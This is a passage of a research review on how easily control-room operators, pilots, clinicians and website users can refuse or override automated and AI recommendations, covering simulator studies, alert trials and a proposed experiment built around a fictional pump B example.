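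Overview displays, which show the main plant values on a large shared screen, made no significant difference to operators' speed in either of the two studies in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024). The 25 licensed operators used their desk screens, an overview, or both to answer questions such as how much water was flowing through a backup system. They took 8.96 seconds per answer on average in the first study and 15.17 seconds in the second, which used a different overview.

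But the researchers had opened all the necessary screens beforehand and told the operators not to touch them. The studies therefore could not show the benefit of not having to navigate to an overview, which may be its main advantage. *Exploring the Effects of Large Screen Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which operators tended to answer faster from the large screen but more accurately from their desk screens.

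Even with the right screen open, licensed operators needed about nine seconds to read a question, find a value and enter the answer. At that speed, an operator who checked two values before rejecting the advice about pump B would have about 12 of the 30 seconds left.

The simulator in the second study modelled a pressurised-water plant, but some of the operators came from boiling-water plants. These operators took about twice as long to answer as those from pressurised-water plants. If unfamiliarity with the plant can double response times on identical screens, much of the delay that Ulrich and Boring measured could plausibly be due to operators not knowing the screens.

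In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) compared desktop computers with touchscreens, using students as reactor operators. Detection tasks produced the highest workload on both, which suggests that the kind of task matters at least as much as the input device. But higher workload does not necessarily mean slower reactions, and students may handle either device differently from operators.

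### Recent work with experienced operators

The most useful missing number is a navigation time from operators who know their digital panels well. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) used data from 36 students and 36 professional operators, and the professionals were suitable for this measurement. But the simulators were simplified, and none of the five GOMS-HRA units analysed was navigation, although Ulrich and Boring had proposed adding it seven years earlier.

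Yang and colleagues tested which statistical curves fit their times. For a tube rupture on one of the simulators, a lognormal curve fit the times for physical actions but not the times for looking up information, and the result for decisions was borderline. The tank example assumes a lognormal curve, so its percentages are approximate even if the median and sigma are right.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, try to predict action times from the layout of a screen. Their model uses the number of elements on the screen, the similarity of their names and the distance the pointer has to travel, with separate settings for students and experienced operators. On new data, its predictions were off by 3.17 seconds on average. That is nearly as much time as a whole screen adds in the tank example, so the model cannot yet reliably predict how much time a designer would save by removing a screen.

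The researchers also fitted the model only to successful trials, after removing extreme values. This is reasonable for predicting a typical time, but a late override is usually one of the slow cases, which are the most likely to have been excluded.

### What simulator crews do not face

Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they probably notice a problem sooner than an operator would several hours into a quiet night shift. The stakes are also lower. Choi and colleagues name stress, workload and the burden of decision as differences from a real accident. Some researchers try to compensate for this with incentives. In the experiment reported in *InSight-R* (2025), six graduate students worked on a digital simulator, and the fastest received a reward. A reward creates time pressure, but it does not reproduce the fear of damaging equipment.

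Reports of real events can fill part of the gap. Xiao, Xia and colleagues also reviewed 59 events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025, and judged that interface deficiencies contributed to 42.6% of them. Such reports show that poor interfaces matter in real operation, but they cannot give an error rate because they don't record how often operators coped with the same interfaces without trouble.

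In these simulator studies, a procedure or an experimenter told participants what to do, and they looked for the right display or control. None of them had to reject a recommendation from an AI system. An operator who doubts the advice about pump B has no procedure step for rejecting it and no link button beside such a step. That operator also has to decide that objecting is worth the effort before opening the first screen.

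## Experiments on consent, veto and the effort of refusing

An operator has to notice that a recommendation is bad before refusing it, and trained professionals often don't. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, a highly automated airliner. Each pilot flew eight descents while air traffic control sent instructions (clearances). The automation acted only with the pilot's consent, and every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object.

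The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

### Errors that pilots did not see

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, for example a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way. The 757 pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

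Olson gives an example of such a surprise in his review of cockpit automation. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent path. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to obey the deleted restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they mostly check the instruments for what they expect to happen.

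At pump B, the technician's work on the sensor creates a goal conflict, because stopping the pump is the wrong action. There would be an implementation conflict if stopping it were right but the software also closed a valve that pump A needs. An operator who agrees with "Stop pump B" and clicks "accept" has no reason to check the valve.

Requiring consent therefore protects a plant when the operator is away from the desk, but not when the operator is there and misses the error. An operator who misses the error accepts the recommendation under consent and lets the countdown run out under exception, so the pump stops either way. The airline pilots who preferred consent because it kept them in control may have overestimated how much control it gave them.

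Automation can also make errors harder to see by saving people work. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to catch a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or wrongly, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering a clearance by hand presumably makes pilots read the altitude.

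Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. Pilots who trust the controllers have less reason to check their instructions. The result for distrust is surprising, since people who distrust a system should check it more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it least, and so could not tell when it was about to do something unusual.

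A faster override helps only operators who notice the error. Among those operators in the tank example, about 65% of overrides were in time when the interface required four screens and a typed reason, compared with 86% when it required one button. The next table gives the share of all operators who override in time, using assumed rates of noticing.

| Operators who notice the problem | In time with four screens and a reason | In time with one button |
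| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 65% | 86% |
| Three quarters | 49% | 65% |
| Half | 33% | 43% |

When only half of the operators notice, the button adds 10 or 11 percentage points instead of 21. Raising the noticing rate from half to three quarters adds 16 points, even if the designer keeps all the screens.

Olson and Sarter's result should carry over fairly well to control rooms, because the pilots were professionals and could refuse what the automation proposed. As in other simulator studies, the pilots were probably more alert than operators at work, especially since every descent contained a conflict. But a pilot in a descent is busier than an operator on a quiet shift.

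### Early without evidence, late without time

An operator who notices a problem must still decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this decision for a proposed air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations. Because no such system existed, they invented incidents and had four controllers, a pilot and an airline flight dispatcher work out together what to do, using a static radar picture.

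In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting. It had just announced a climb, so nobody knew its altitude, and the participants could not agree on where it would go. One controller wanted to take all the incoming aircraft under direct control immediately. The others objected that this would suddenly give them far too many aircraft to handle. Taking over only the nearest ones would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled aircraft in the same airspace, which they thought could make matters worse. A general warning was of little use because nobody could say what the silent aircraft would do. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

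Dekker and Woods conclude that controllers cannot decide when to intervene without also deciding how. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft, because controllers don't yet know which are in danger, and they have little evidence to justify it. If they wait, they know more, but only have time to instruct a few aircraft and have to take more authority away from each. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that neither training nor experience can remove it.

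Controllers may even learn the wrong lesson from experience. If a controller intervenes early and nothing goes wrong, nobody finds out whether the intervention was necessary, so controllers may go back to waiting longer until a narrow escape makes them intervene early again.

An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because it only hands the choice to whoever sets the threshold. Dekker and Woods say that thresholds are typically too early or too late. They would prefer automation that continuously reports how much effort it needs to keep things on target, so the supervisor can see trouble building up and ask about the cause.

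The length of the override path affects how long an operator can afford to wait. Suppose the operator at pump B initially has an even chance of misjudging the recommendation, and every 15 seconds of checking halves that chance. After t seconds it is

chance of misjudging = 0.5 × 2^(−t ÷ 15)

A "reject" button on the banner takes about 3 seconds to use, so the operator can spend 27 of the 30 seconds checking, which reduces the chance of a misjudgement to 14%. The five-step rejection takes about 22 seconds, which leaves 8 seconds for checking, and the chance of a misjudgement is still 35%. A slow override can therefore lead to worse decisions as well as late ones, because an operator who knows the override is slow has to decide sooner.

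This benefit depends on the evidence improving with time. The controllers could have waited longer without learning anything about the silent pilot's intentions.

The study had six participants and no time limit, so it cannot show how often the dilemma makes an override late. Dekker and Woods set no limit so that the group would explore as many solutions as possible. The study does show that experienced people can find every available intervention unattractive, and a deadline would probably not have helped them.

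The operator at pump B has an easier choice than the controllers. Taking over a stream of aircraft is a lot of work, but rejecting one recommendation takes a single command, and the operator can still stop the pump later if the bearing really is failing. Operators have less reason to wait for more evidence when an early override takes little effort and they can withdraw it.

### When refusing takes a phone call

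Pilots seem to have more trouble overriding automation through its interface than by taking over manually. Olson cites a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding concerned reprogramming the system. But pilots may reprogram the system more often than they take over manually, so reprogramming isn't necessarily harder each time.

Hospital trials have tested more directly whether effort discourages refusal. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to one of two ways of preventing this combination.

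In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the practice. In the other group, the ordering software blocked the order and displayed a warning. To get the drug anyway, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state in the warning window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason in response to only seven alerts. Like an AI recommendation, the warning is advice from software that a professional has to make an effort to refuse.

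The blocking alert cut the share of cases in which clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes by about half, from 86.5% of the 148 control cases to 43% of the 194 alerts. Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made reordering 88% less likely, but that figure fits the reduction in the odds, not in the probability.

But the alert also stopped or delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not receive preventive treatment with it. Two others received warfarin one and three days late. The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical, because it was so convinced that the alert would work.

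The trial is good evidence that a hard-to-refuse alert changes what professionals do, and that some of the refusals it prevents are justified. It does not isolate the effect of effort, because the warning also told clinicians that the combination was "completely prohibited" except in urgent cases, and some may have complied because of that wording rather than to avoid the phone call. The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed when the trial ended.

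Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a much smaller obstacle in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. They randomised 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings against combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group could ignore the warning, while the other had to respond to it. Clinicians gave up the order in 28% of cases when they could ignore the warning and in 25% when they had to respond. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

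Requiring a response made no detectable difference, but an alert that usually required a phone call made a large one. The trials involved different drugs and control groups, so they cannot show how much effort it takes to change a decision. Rejecting the advice about pump B takes more work than responding to a warning but probably less than phoning a pharmacy, and its effect on trained operators could be anywhere between the two.

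Clinicians resemble operators in their training and in their responsibility for other people's safety. But they did not have to act within seconds, and they had a strong reason to insist when a patient needed a drug. An operator with only a vague doubt about a vibration reading may give up sooner.

### One click further away

Much less effort than making a phone call deterred website visitors from refusing. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that interrupted their normal browsing with requests for consent to online tracking. Some requests had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others had only "accept all" there, so refusing meant opening another page.

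Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised agreement by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) for requests that blocked the website and by 23.1 points for banners that did not. Each participant saw every version several times, so stable differences between people in how much they cared about privacy cannot explain the result.

Participants rarely looked beyond the first page, clicking "more options" only 88 times, or 6.9% of the time. When Nouwens and colleagues asked participants why their answers did not match their ideal settings, the most common reason they gave was the design of the interface. Some felt forced to accept, although they could have refused on the second page.

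The comparison is very similar in form to the choice between a "reject" button on the pump B banner and a rejection procedure on a separate page, but the participants were mostly young, university-educated and recruited largely through a computer science mailing list. They had no duty to get the answer right, and little seemed to depend on any single click. The 22-point difference shows that one extra page can be enough to change what people choose, but it is not an estimate of the effect on control-room operators.

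One extra page changed many answers here, whereas a required response had no detectable effect on clinicians. This may be because people choose whatever gets them back to their main task. Clinicians got the order they wanted by overriding the warning, while website visitors got to the page they wanted by clicking "accept all". An operator who is busy with something else can clear the pump B banner fastest by accepting, so in this respect the operator is more like the website visitor.

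The blocking requests and the banners produced similar answers, but participants ignored the banners more than three times as often. Ignoring a request may be harmless on a website, but it would matter under management by exception. A message in the middle of the screen would probably get more responses, but it could cover the readings the operator needs to judge the recommendation.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

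Designers sometimes add effort to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were based on the wrong ingredient.

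Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer. None of these obstacles made accepting the suggestion harder once it had appeared.

The table shows what participants did when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient.

| Result when the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Extra effort before the advice | No AI |
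| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the correct ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The extra effort recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing bad advice. The effect was weaker for the full decision, which also included the replacement. Participants followed the wrong advice in 30% of cases when they saw it immediately and in 26% when they had to make an effort first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

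Across all questions, participants chose the correct ingredient 57% of the time with the extra effort and 56% without it. Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, these averages imply that the extra effort lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. This drop may be due to chance. If it is real, the extra effort improves overall accuracy only when the AI is fairly unreliable. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would rise by 19 points on the one question in twenty that the AI got wrong and fall by 5 points on the other nineteen, so people would get fewer answers right overall. In a plant, though, accepting one dangerous recommendation can do more damage than many needless refusals.

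People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, and participants found the designs that required extra effort more complex. Operators might therefore look for ways around them, especially if the advice is usually good.

The direct relevance to operators is limited because the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake except a small bonus for the top performer. A 30-second wait would also use up the entire veto window for pump B if the countdown were already running. Asking the operator to judge the vibration reading before seeing the recommendation is more promising, but only when there is time, for example under management by consent in a process that changes slowly.

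### Effort on accepting and effort on refusing

Friction is extra effort that a designer adds to an action. Its effect depends on whether it makes accepting or refusing harder.

| Extra effort on | When the recommendation is wrong | When the recommendation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting | More operators may catch the error | Some operators may act late or refuse needlessly |
| Refusing | More operators may let the error through | Fewer operators may refuse by mistake |

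A simple model shows how effort changes a decision. Let q be the probability, in the operator's judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation costs L, and refusing a right one costs G. Accepting takes effort f and refusing takes effort e, both measured in the same units as L and G. The expected cost of accepting is q × L + f, and that of refusing is (1 − q) × G + e. Refusing is the better choice when

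q > (G + e − f) ÷ (L + G)

If L and G are both 10 and neither choice takes any effort, the operator should refuse when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Adding an effort of 2 to refusing raises the threshold for refusing from 50% to 60%, so an operator who is 55% sure that the recommendation is wrong accepts it. Adding the same effort to accepting instead lowers the threshold to 40%. Adding equal effort to both leaves it at 50%, but operators take longer to choose.

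The model also gives a reason to doubt that one extra page would affect operators' decisions as much as it affected website visitors'. If L and G are 1,000 instead of 10, adding an effort of 2 to refusing raises the threshold only from 50% to 50.1%, so a few clicks should hardly matter to an operator who fully appreciates how serious a wrong stop would be.

However, the decision depends on the harm the operator expects at that moment. An operator who has accepted a hundred recommendations without trouble may expect very little harm. The clinicians in the trial of the blocking alert also had serious harm to consider, yet they reordered the drug only half as often.

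In the five-step procedure for pump B, nearly all the effort goes into refusing. Under management by consent, the designer could move the confirmation step from "reject" to "accept", which would give the operator another chance to remember the technician.

Under management by exception, a designer can't make accepting a recommendation harder, because accepting requires no click. Any step the designer adds to the operator's response makes only refusing harder. A designer who wants operators to think before they accept has to get them to do so before the countdown starts, or require their consent.

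## Experiments with AI advice in simulated control rooms

Studies of pilots, clinicians and website visitors provide only indirect evidence about control-room operators. Researchers from Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and several partners came closer to the real setting by recording how people responded to an AI system's advice while operating a simulated chemical plant. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. Several other papers analyse the same experiment, so they don't confirm one another independently.

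### A formaldehyde plant with an AI adviser

The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Participants worked with three displays. The first gave an overview of the plant, and the second showed a mimic, a live diagram of one section with its controls. The third was a support panel with an alarm list and trend graphs. For some participants, it also had on-screen procedures and a box of AI suggestions.

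The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff, and their average age was 25. After an hour of training, they dealt with three faults, each lasting up to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. If the pressure drops too far, air gets in and can form a flammable mixture.
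2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A cooling fault sets off a flood of alarms. Only a field worker can repair it, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until then.

The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups.

| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
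| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | No | Paper | No |
| Paper | Yes | Paper | No |
| On-screen | Yes | On screen | No |
| AI | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Participants opened an on-screen procedure by clicking a plant section and then the alarm's name. The paper version was a booklet with a table of contents and coloured tabs.

### How the AI forms its advice

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision-support AI that combines two models. One is a dynamic influence diagram, a network linking plant conditions, possible actions and their consequences. Experts built it partly from the physics of the equipment. It tracks the plant over time, so it can predict a failure before an alarm sounds.

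The influence diagram compares actions by their expected utility. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives the formula:

expected utility of an action = sum over all possible states of (utility of the action in that state × probability of that state)

At the fictional pump B, either the bearing is failing or the reading is false.

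| Action | Bearing is failing | Reading is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop pump B | −10 | −50 |
| Keep it running | −100 | 0 |

Suppose the vibration data make a failing bearing 80% likely. The expected utility of stopping the pump is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−50) = −18, and that of keeping it running is −80, so the AI recommends stopping. The operator, who knows about the technician, thinks a failing bearing is only 10% likely, which changes the expected utilities to −46 for stopping and −10 for keeping the pump running. The AI and the operator assign the same utilities to the outcomes and both calculate correctly, but the AI has no information about the technician.

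The other model supplies exact settings, such as how far to open the nitrogen valve. It was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for keeping the process close to its targets. As a safeguard, participants see its exact value only if it falls within the range the influence diagram considers suitable. Otherwise they see just the range. This catches disagreements between the two models, but it would not catch an error caused by a fact missing from both, such as the technician at pump B.

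Participants accepted a suggestion by clicking an "acknowledge" button and then carrying out the steps by hand. The box blinked whenever the advice changed. The papers describe no "reject" button, but participants could refuse the advice by ignoring it.

Here, refusing a recommendation took no effort and accepting one took an extra click, which is the reverse of the five-step procedure for pump B. A refusal also could not come too late, because the AI never operated the plant itself.

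### Faster on single faults, little help in the alarm flood

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups using data from 87 of the participants. On the first two faults, the AI group reacted and recovered significantly faster than the on-screen group and set off fewer alarms. The AI group was probably faster partly because the AI could announce a fault before the first alarm, which gave operators a head start. The earlier alarm in the tank example had the same effect.

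The AI group did not fail significantly less often on any of the three faults. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. This was one of ten comparisons for that fault, so the difference may well be due to chance.

On-screen procedures made little difference compared with paper. Participants who used them responded faster to the first fault, but their failure rate did not differ significantly on any fault. Clicking through to a procedure apparently took about as long as looking it up in a booklet.

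To estimate each group's chance of success, Amazu and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on each other, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. Both models put the chance of success on the first fault at 94% or higher for every group. The table shows their estimates for the other two faults.

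| Fault and model | Baseline | Paper | On-screen | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the Bayesian network ranks the paper group first and the AI group third, while the logistic regression ranks the AI group first. This is probably because the regression has a single coefficient for the group. It seems to treat the four groups as steps on a scale, so it can hardly show anything but a steady rise or fall from baseline to AI. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction and is probably more reliable here, but its gap between 52% and 31% amounts to only about five people and could be due to chance.

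Abbas and colleagues compared the on-screen and AI groups more closely. The AI group reported a lower workload on a questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration. It also scored lower on situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. This fits Olson's account of pilots who knew less about their aircraft when a computer entered the clearances for them.

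However, the paper's abstract says that situation awareness increased, while its discussion says that it was lower with the AI. The preprint also contradicts itself about which group performed better overall, but the published version says the AI group did.

In an older experiment described by Abbas and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested a system that helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. However, the participants were again students, and faster decisions with good advice don't show how people respond to bad advice.

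### What participants did with the advice

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that, according to observers, several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a full procedure. When the AI's suggestions seemed to conflict with the procedures, participants stopped using the AI.

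Participants also frequently forgot to click "acknowledge", so the number of clicks is a poor measure of acceptance. A participant who didn't click may have refused the suggestion, missed it, or followed it and forgotten the button. A "reject" button would have helped the researchers tell these cases apart.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but they all kept responding to other alarms as well. If people can't follow a supervisor's direct instruction in these conditions, they may not pay much attention to a suggestion box either.

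One accident in the simulator shows that a single mistaken click can trigger a single-action control. A participant who wanted to close a mimic clicked "emergency shutdown" by mistake. Both buttons were blue. The researchers had already changed the colour of the shutdown button once, after another participant pressed it by accident.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that the AI not show its suggestions immediately, and that operators rely on their own judgement before choosing whether to look. This resembles the delayed advice that Buçinca and colleagues tested and has the same drawback under management by exception, because the countdown would already be running before operators saw the suggestion.

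None of these observations show whether participants could have caught bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's settings as "ideally optimal" and describe no deliberate errors in them. They measure participants' performance partly by how far they departed from the AI's values. On that measure, every refusal counts against the participant, so the data cannot show when a refusal was justified.

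Trust ratings did not reliably show whether participants had followed the AI's advice. One participant relied on the on-screen procedures, ignored the AI and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust rating than did another participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed, in hindsight, that the AI's advice would have worked.

### Predicting failure from interface behaviour

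In the 2025 paper, Amazu and colleagues mainly aimed to predict from the simulator's logs whether a participant would succeed. They used records that a real control room could also collect, such as the number of alarms, the number of mimics opened and the time until the first control action. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and the logistic regression 86%.

Much of this accuracy comes from knowing which fault the participant faced. The network's estimates imply that someone who always predicted success on the first two faults and failure in the alarm flood would be right about 82% of the time. The remaining variables therefore add roughly 7 percentage points.

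The number of alarms was the network's strongest predictor, but it is partly a result of failure. A participant who is losing control sets off more alarms, and in the alarm flood the researchers defined failure by a very high reactor temperature, which triggers its own alarm. They also counted alarms over the whole session, but a control room would need a warning before the session ended.

Reaction time, measured up to the participant's first switch from automatic to manual control, did not improve either model. This is only weak evidence against the importance of speed, because these faults played out over many minutes. In the tank example, too, 20 extra seconds hardly mattered when operators had ten minutes.

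Opening more mimics was associated with fewer failures in the logistic regression, after controlling for the other variables. Navigation is therefore not always wasted effort, and participants who looked at more of the plant may have understood it better. Participants who kept the plant running longer may also have had more time to open screens.

Abbas and colleagues report an even higher accuracy, 95.8%, for a model that predicts operator failure in the alarm flood second by second. They suggest that such a model could offer to take over when it predicts failure. But they do not describe testing it on new participants, and an offer to take over gives an overloaded operator one more recommendation to judge.

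### The experiment that is missing

None of the formaldehyde-plant studies varied the number of steps needed to reject the AI's advice. The groups differed in their alarms, their procedures and whether they had AI advice. Everyone in the AI group could reject the advice by doing nothing.

An experiment on rejection could use the same kind of simulator, but with experienced operators who have practised every version of the interface until they are fluent. Otherwise, one design might be slower only because it is less familiar. The main comparison would be between a "reject" button on the banner and the five-step procedure from pump B. A version with all the screens but no typed reason would separate the delay caused by navigating from the delay caused by typing.

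Each operator would use every version, in an order that varies between operators. In every version, accepting the advice would take one click and the banner would show the same reasons for it. If operators had to open the advice panel to see the reasons, the longer path might improve their judgement as well as slow them down, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

Some of the advice has to be wrong, in ways that differ in how hard they are to spot:

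- The AI relies on a stuck sensor, while a second sensor on the same display shows a different value.
- The AI lacks a fact that the operator learned at the start of the shift, like the technician's work at pump B.
- The recommended action is right but has an unwanted side effect, the kind of conflict that Olson and Sarter's pilots were particularly bad at detecting.

Half the operators would work under management by consent with no deadline, and the other half under management by exception. Comparing the groups would show whether extra screens only delay refusals or also discourage them.

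| Condition | If screens only cause delay | If screens also discourage refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent, no deadline | Operators reject as much wrong advice with either design, but more slowly with the screens | Operators reject less wrong advice with the screens |
| Exception, short veto window | Some operators start a rejection and run out of time | Some operators notice the error but never start a rejection |

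The length of the veto window should be based on a pilot study that measures how long operators take to decide. In the tank calculation, the gap between the designs is widest when the window is slightly longer than the median decision time. Testing a window of that length and another four times as long would show whether the calculation holds for real operators.

The software should record the time of every click, including rejections that operators begin and abandon. An eye tracker can show when an operator first looks at the banner, but not whether the operator realised that the advice was wrong. Asking about this during the session would make operators warier, and some participants at the formaldehyde plant found questions during the task intrusive. It would be better to replay the session afterwards and ask the operator what they were thinking at each recommendation.

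Researchers should also count how often operators reject good advice. An easy-to-use "reject" button could lead to more hasty refusals and accidental clicks, and a study that included only wrong advice would miss these mistakes.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong recommendations for each design is about

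n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong recommendations that operators reject in time with each design. In the tank example, these were 65% and 86% when everyone noticed the problem, which gives n = 62. If only half of the operators notice, the shares fall to 33% and 43%, and n rises to about 366. The formula assumes that responses are independent, which is not quite true when each operator contributes several.

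Wrong advice also has to be fairly rare, or operators will start to distrust all the advice. If each operator receives six wrong recommendations with each of the two main designs, and 10% of all recommendations are wrong, each operator needs 120 recommendations, which take six hours in the simulator at one every three minutes. Under management by exception, where each design needs 62 wrong recommendations in total, 11 operators would be enough. If each design needed 366, the experiment would require 61 operators. Making a quarter of the advice wrong would shorten the sessions to about two and a half hours, but operators would then probably check the advice more carefully than they would at work.

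## What operators do in working control rooms

Operators often don't open screens, even when they need the information on them. Most of the evidence comes from the NRC's 2002 report on interface management, which is the work of finding, opening and arranging screens. Its researchers wanted to know whether this work interferes with running a plant.

The NRC reviewed published studies, interviewed ten specialists, visited plants, drew on two simulator studies and asked four experts for a safety review. Most of the specialists designed or studied control-room screens, but they included an anaesthesiologist and a manager from a financial institution. The NRC counts seven process facilities among its visits but describes only five plants at three sites: two nuclear plants outside the United States and three plants at an American chemical complex.

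On the visits, operators walked the researchers through tasks such as finding a display after an alarm or changing a setpoint. The first nuclear plant had been running for about ten years, but its operators did these tasks in a simulator. The second nuclear plant was still in testing. Only the chemical complex was in everyday production and had fully computer-based control rooms.

### Too little attention or too little information

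People need both attention and information to do a task well. The NRC researchers derived two effects from this, one for each shortage.

| Effect | What the operator does | Example at pump B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource-limited | Spends attention on the screens and has less left for the plant | While looking for the vibration trend, the operator misses a temperature alarm on the vessel |
| Data-limited | Concentrates on the plant and skips the screens, so acts only on what is already visible | The operator never opens the trend, and doesn't see that the reading jumped when work on the sensor began |

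The same operator may suffer from both in one shift. The NRC researchers could not establish when operators switch from one to the other, or how much attention the screens can take before control of the plant gets worse.

### Attention lost to the screens

Some of the evidence for the resource-limited effect comes from outside control rooms. In a 1995 road test, professional truck drivers kept to their lane less well while they used a text-messaging system, tuned the radio or made a phone call. A later simulator experiment found a similar but weaker effect, and the paper suggested that real driving leaves less attention to spare. If this is also true of running a plant, simulator studies will underestimate how much screens distract operators.

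In another experiment, 30 engineers allocated resources on a simulated factory floor. They were slowest with overlapping windows that they had to rearrange, and about 8 to 12 percent less accurate than with side-by-side windows or two monitors. The lower accuracy suggests that rearranging windows interfered with the engineers' decisions as well as taking time.

The report describes a simulation at the second nuclear plant in which an operator lost his way among the displays for about 20 minutes. A supervisor came to help, and they tried to make sense of the values without realising that they had the wrong display open. The NRC researchers presume that the operator neglected the plant in the meantime. However, none of the specialists they interviewed considered getting lost like this typical.

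An override can also fail when its control is within reach. The report retells a case from a ship simulator. The left side of the console controlled the port engine and the right side controlled the starboard engine, but any of the three screens above them could show either engine. A sailor troubleshooting one engine put its display above the other engine's controls, then used those controls to try to shut down the engine on the display. After nearly half a minute without success, the sailor suggested that the simulator had a fault. At sea, one engine would have throttled back hard while the other ran at full power, and the ship would have turned sharply at high speed.

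The sailor's controls were ordinary hardware in a fixed place, and only the displays could move. Giving an override control its own fixed place may therefore not be enough if the information that goes with it can appear anywhere.

### Pages that busy operators leave unopened

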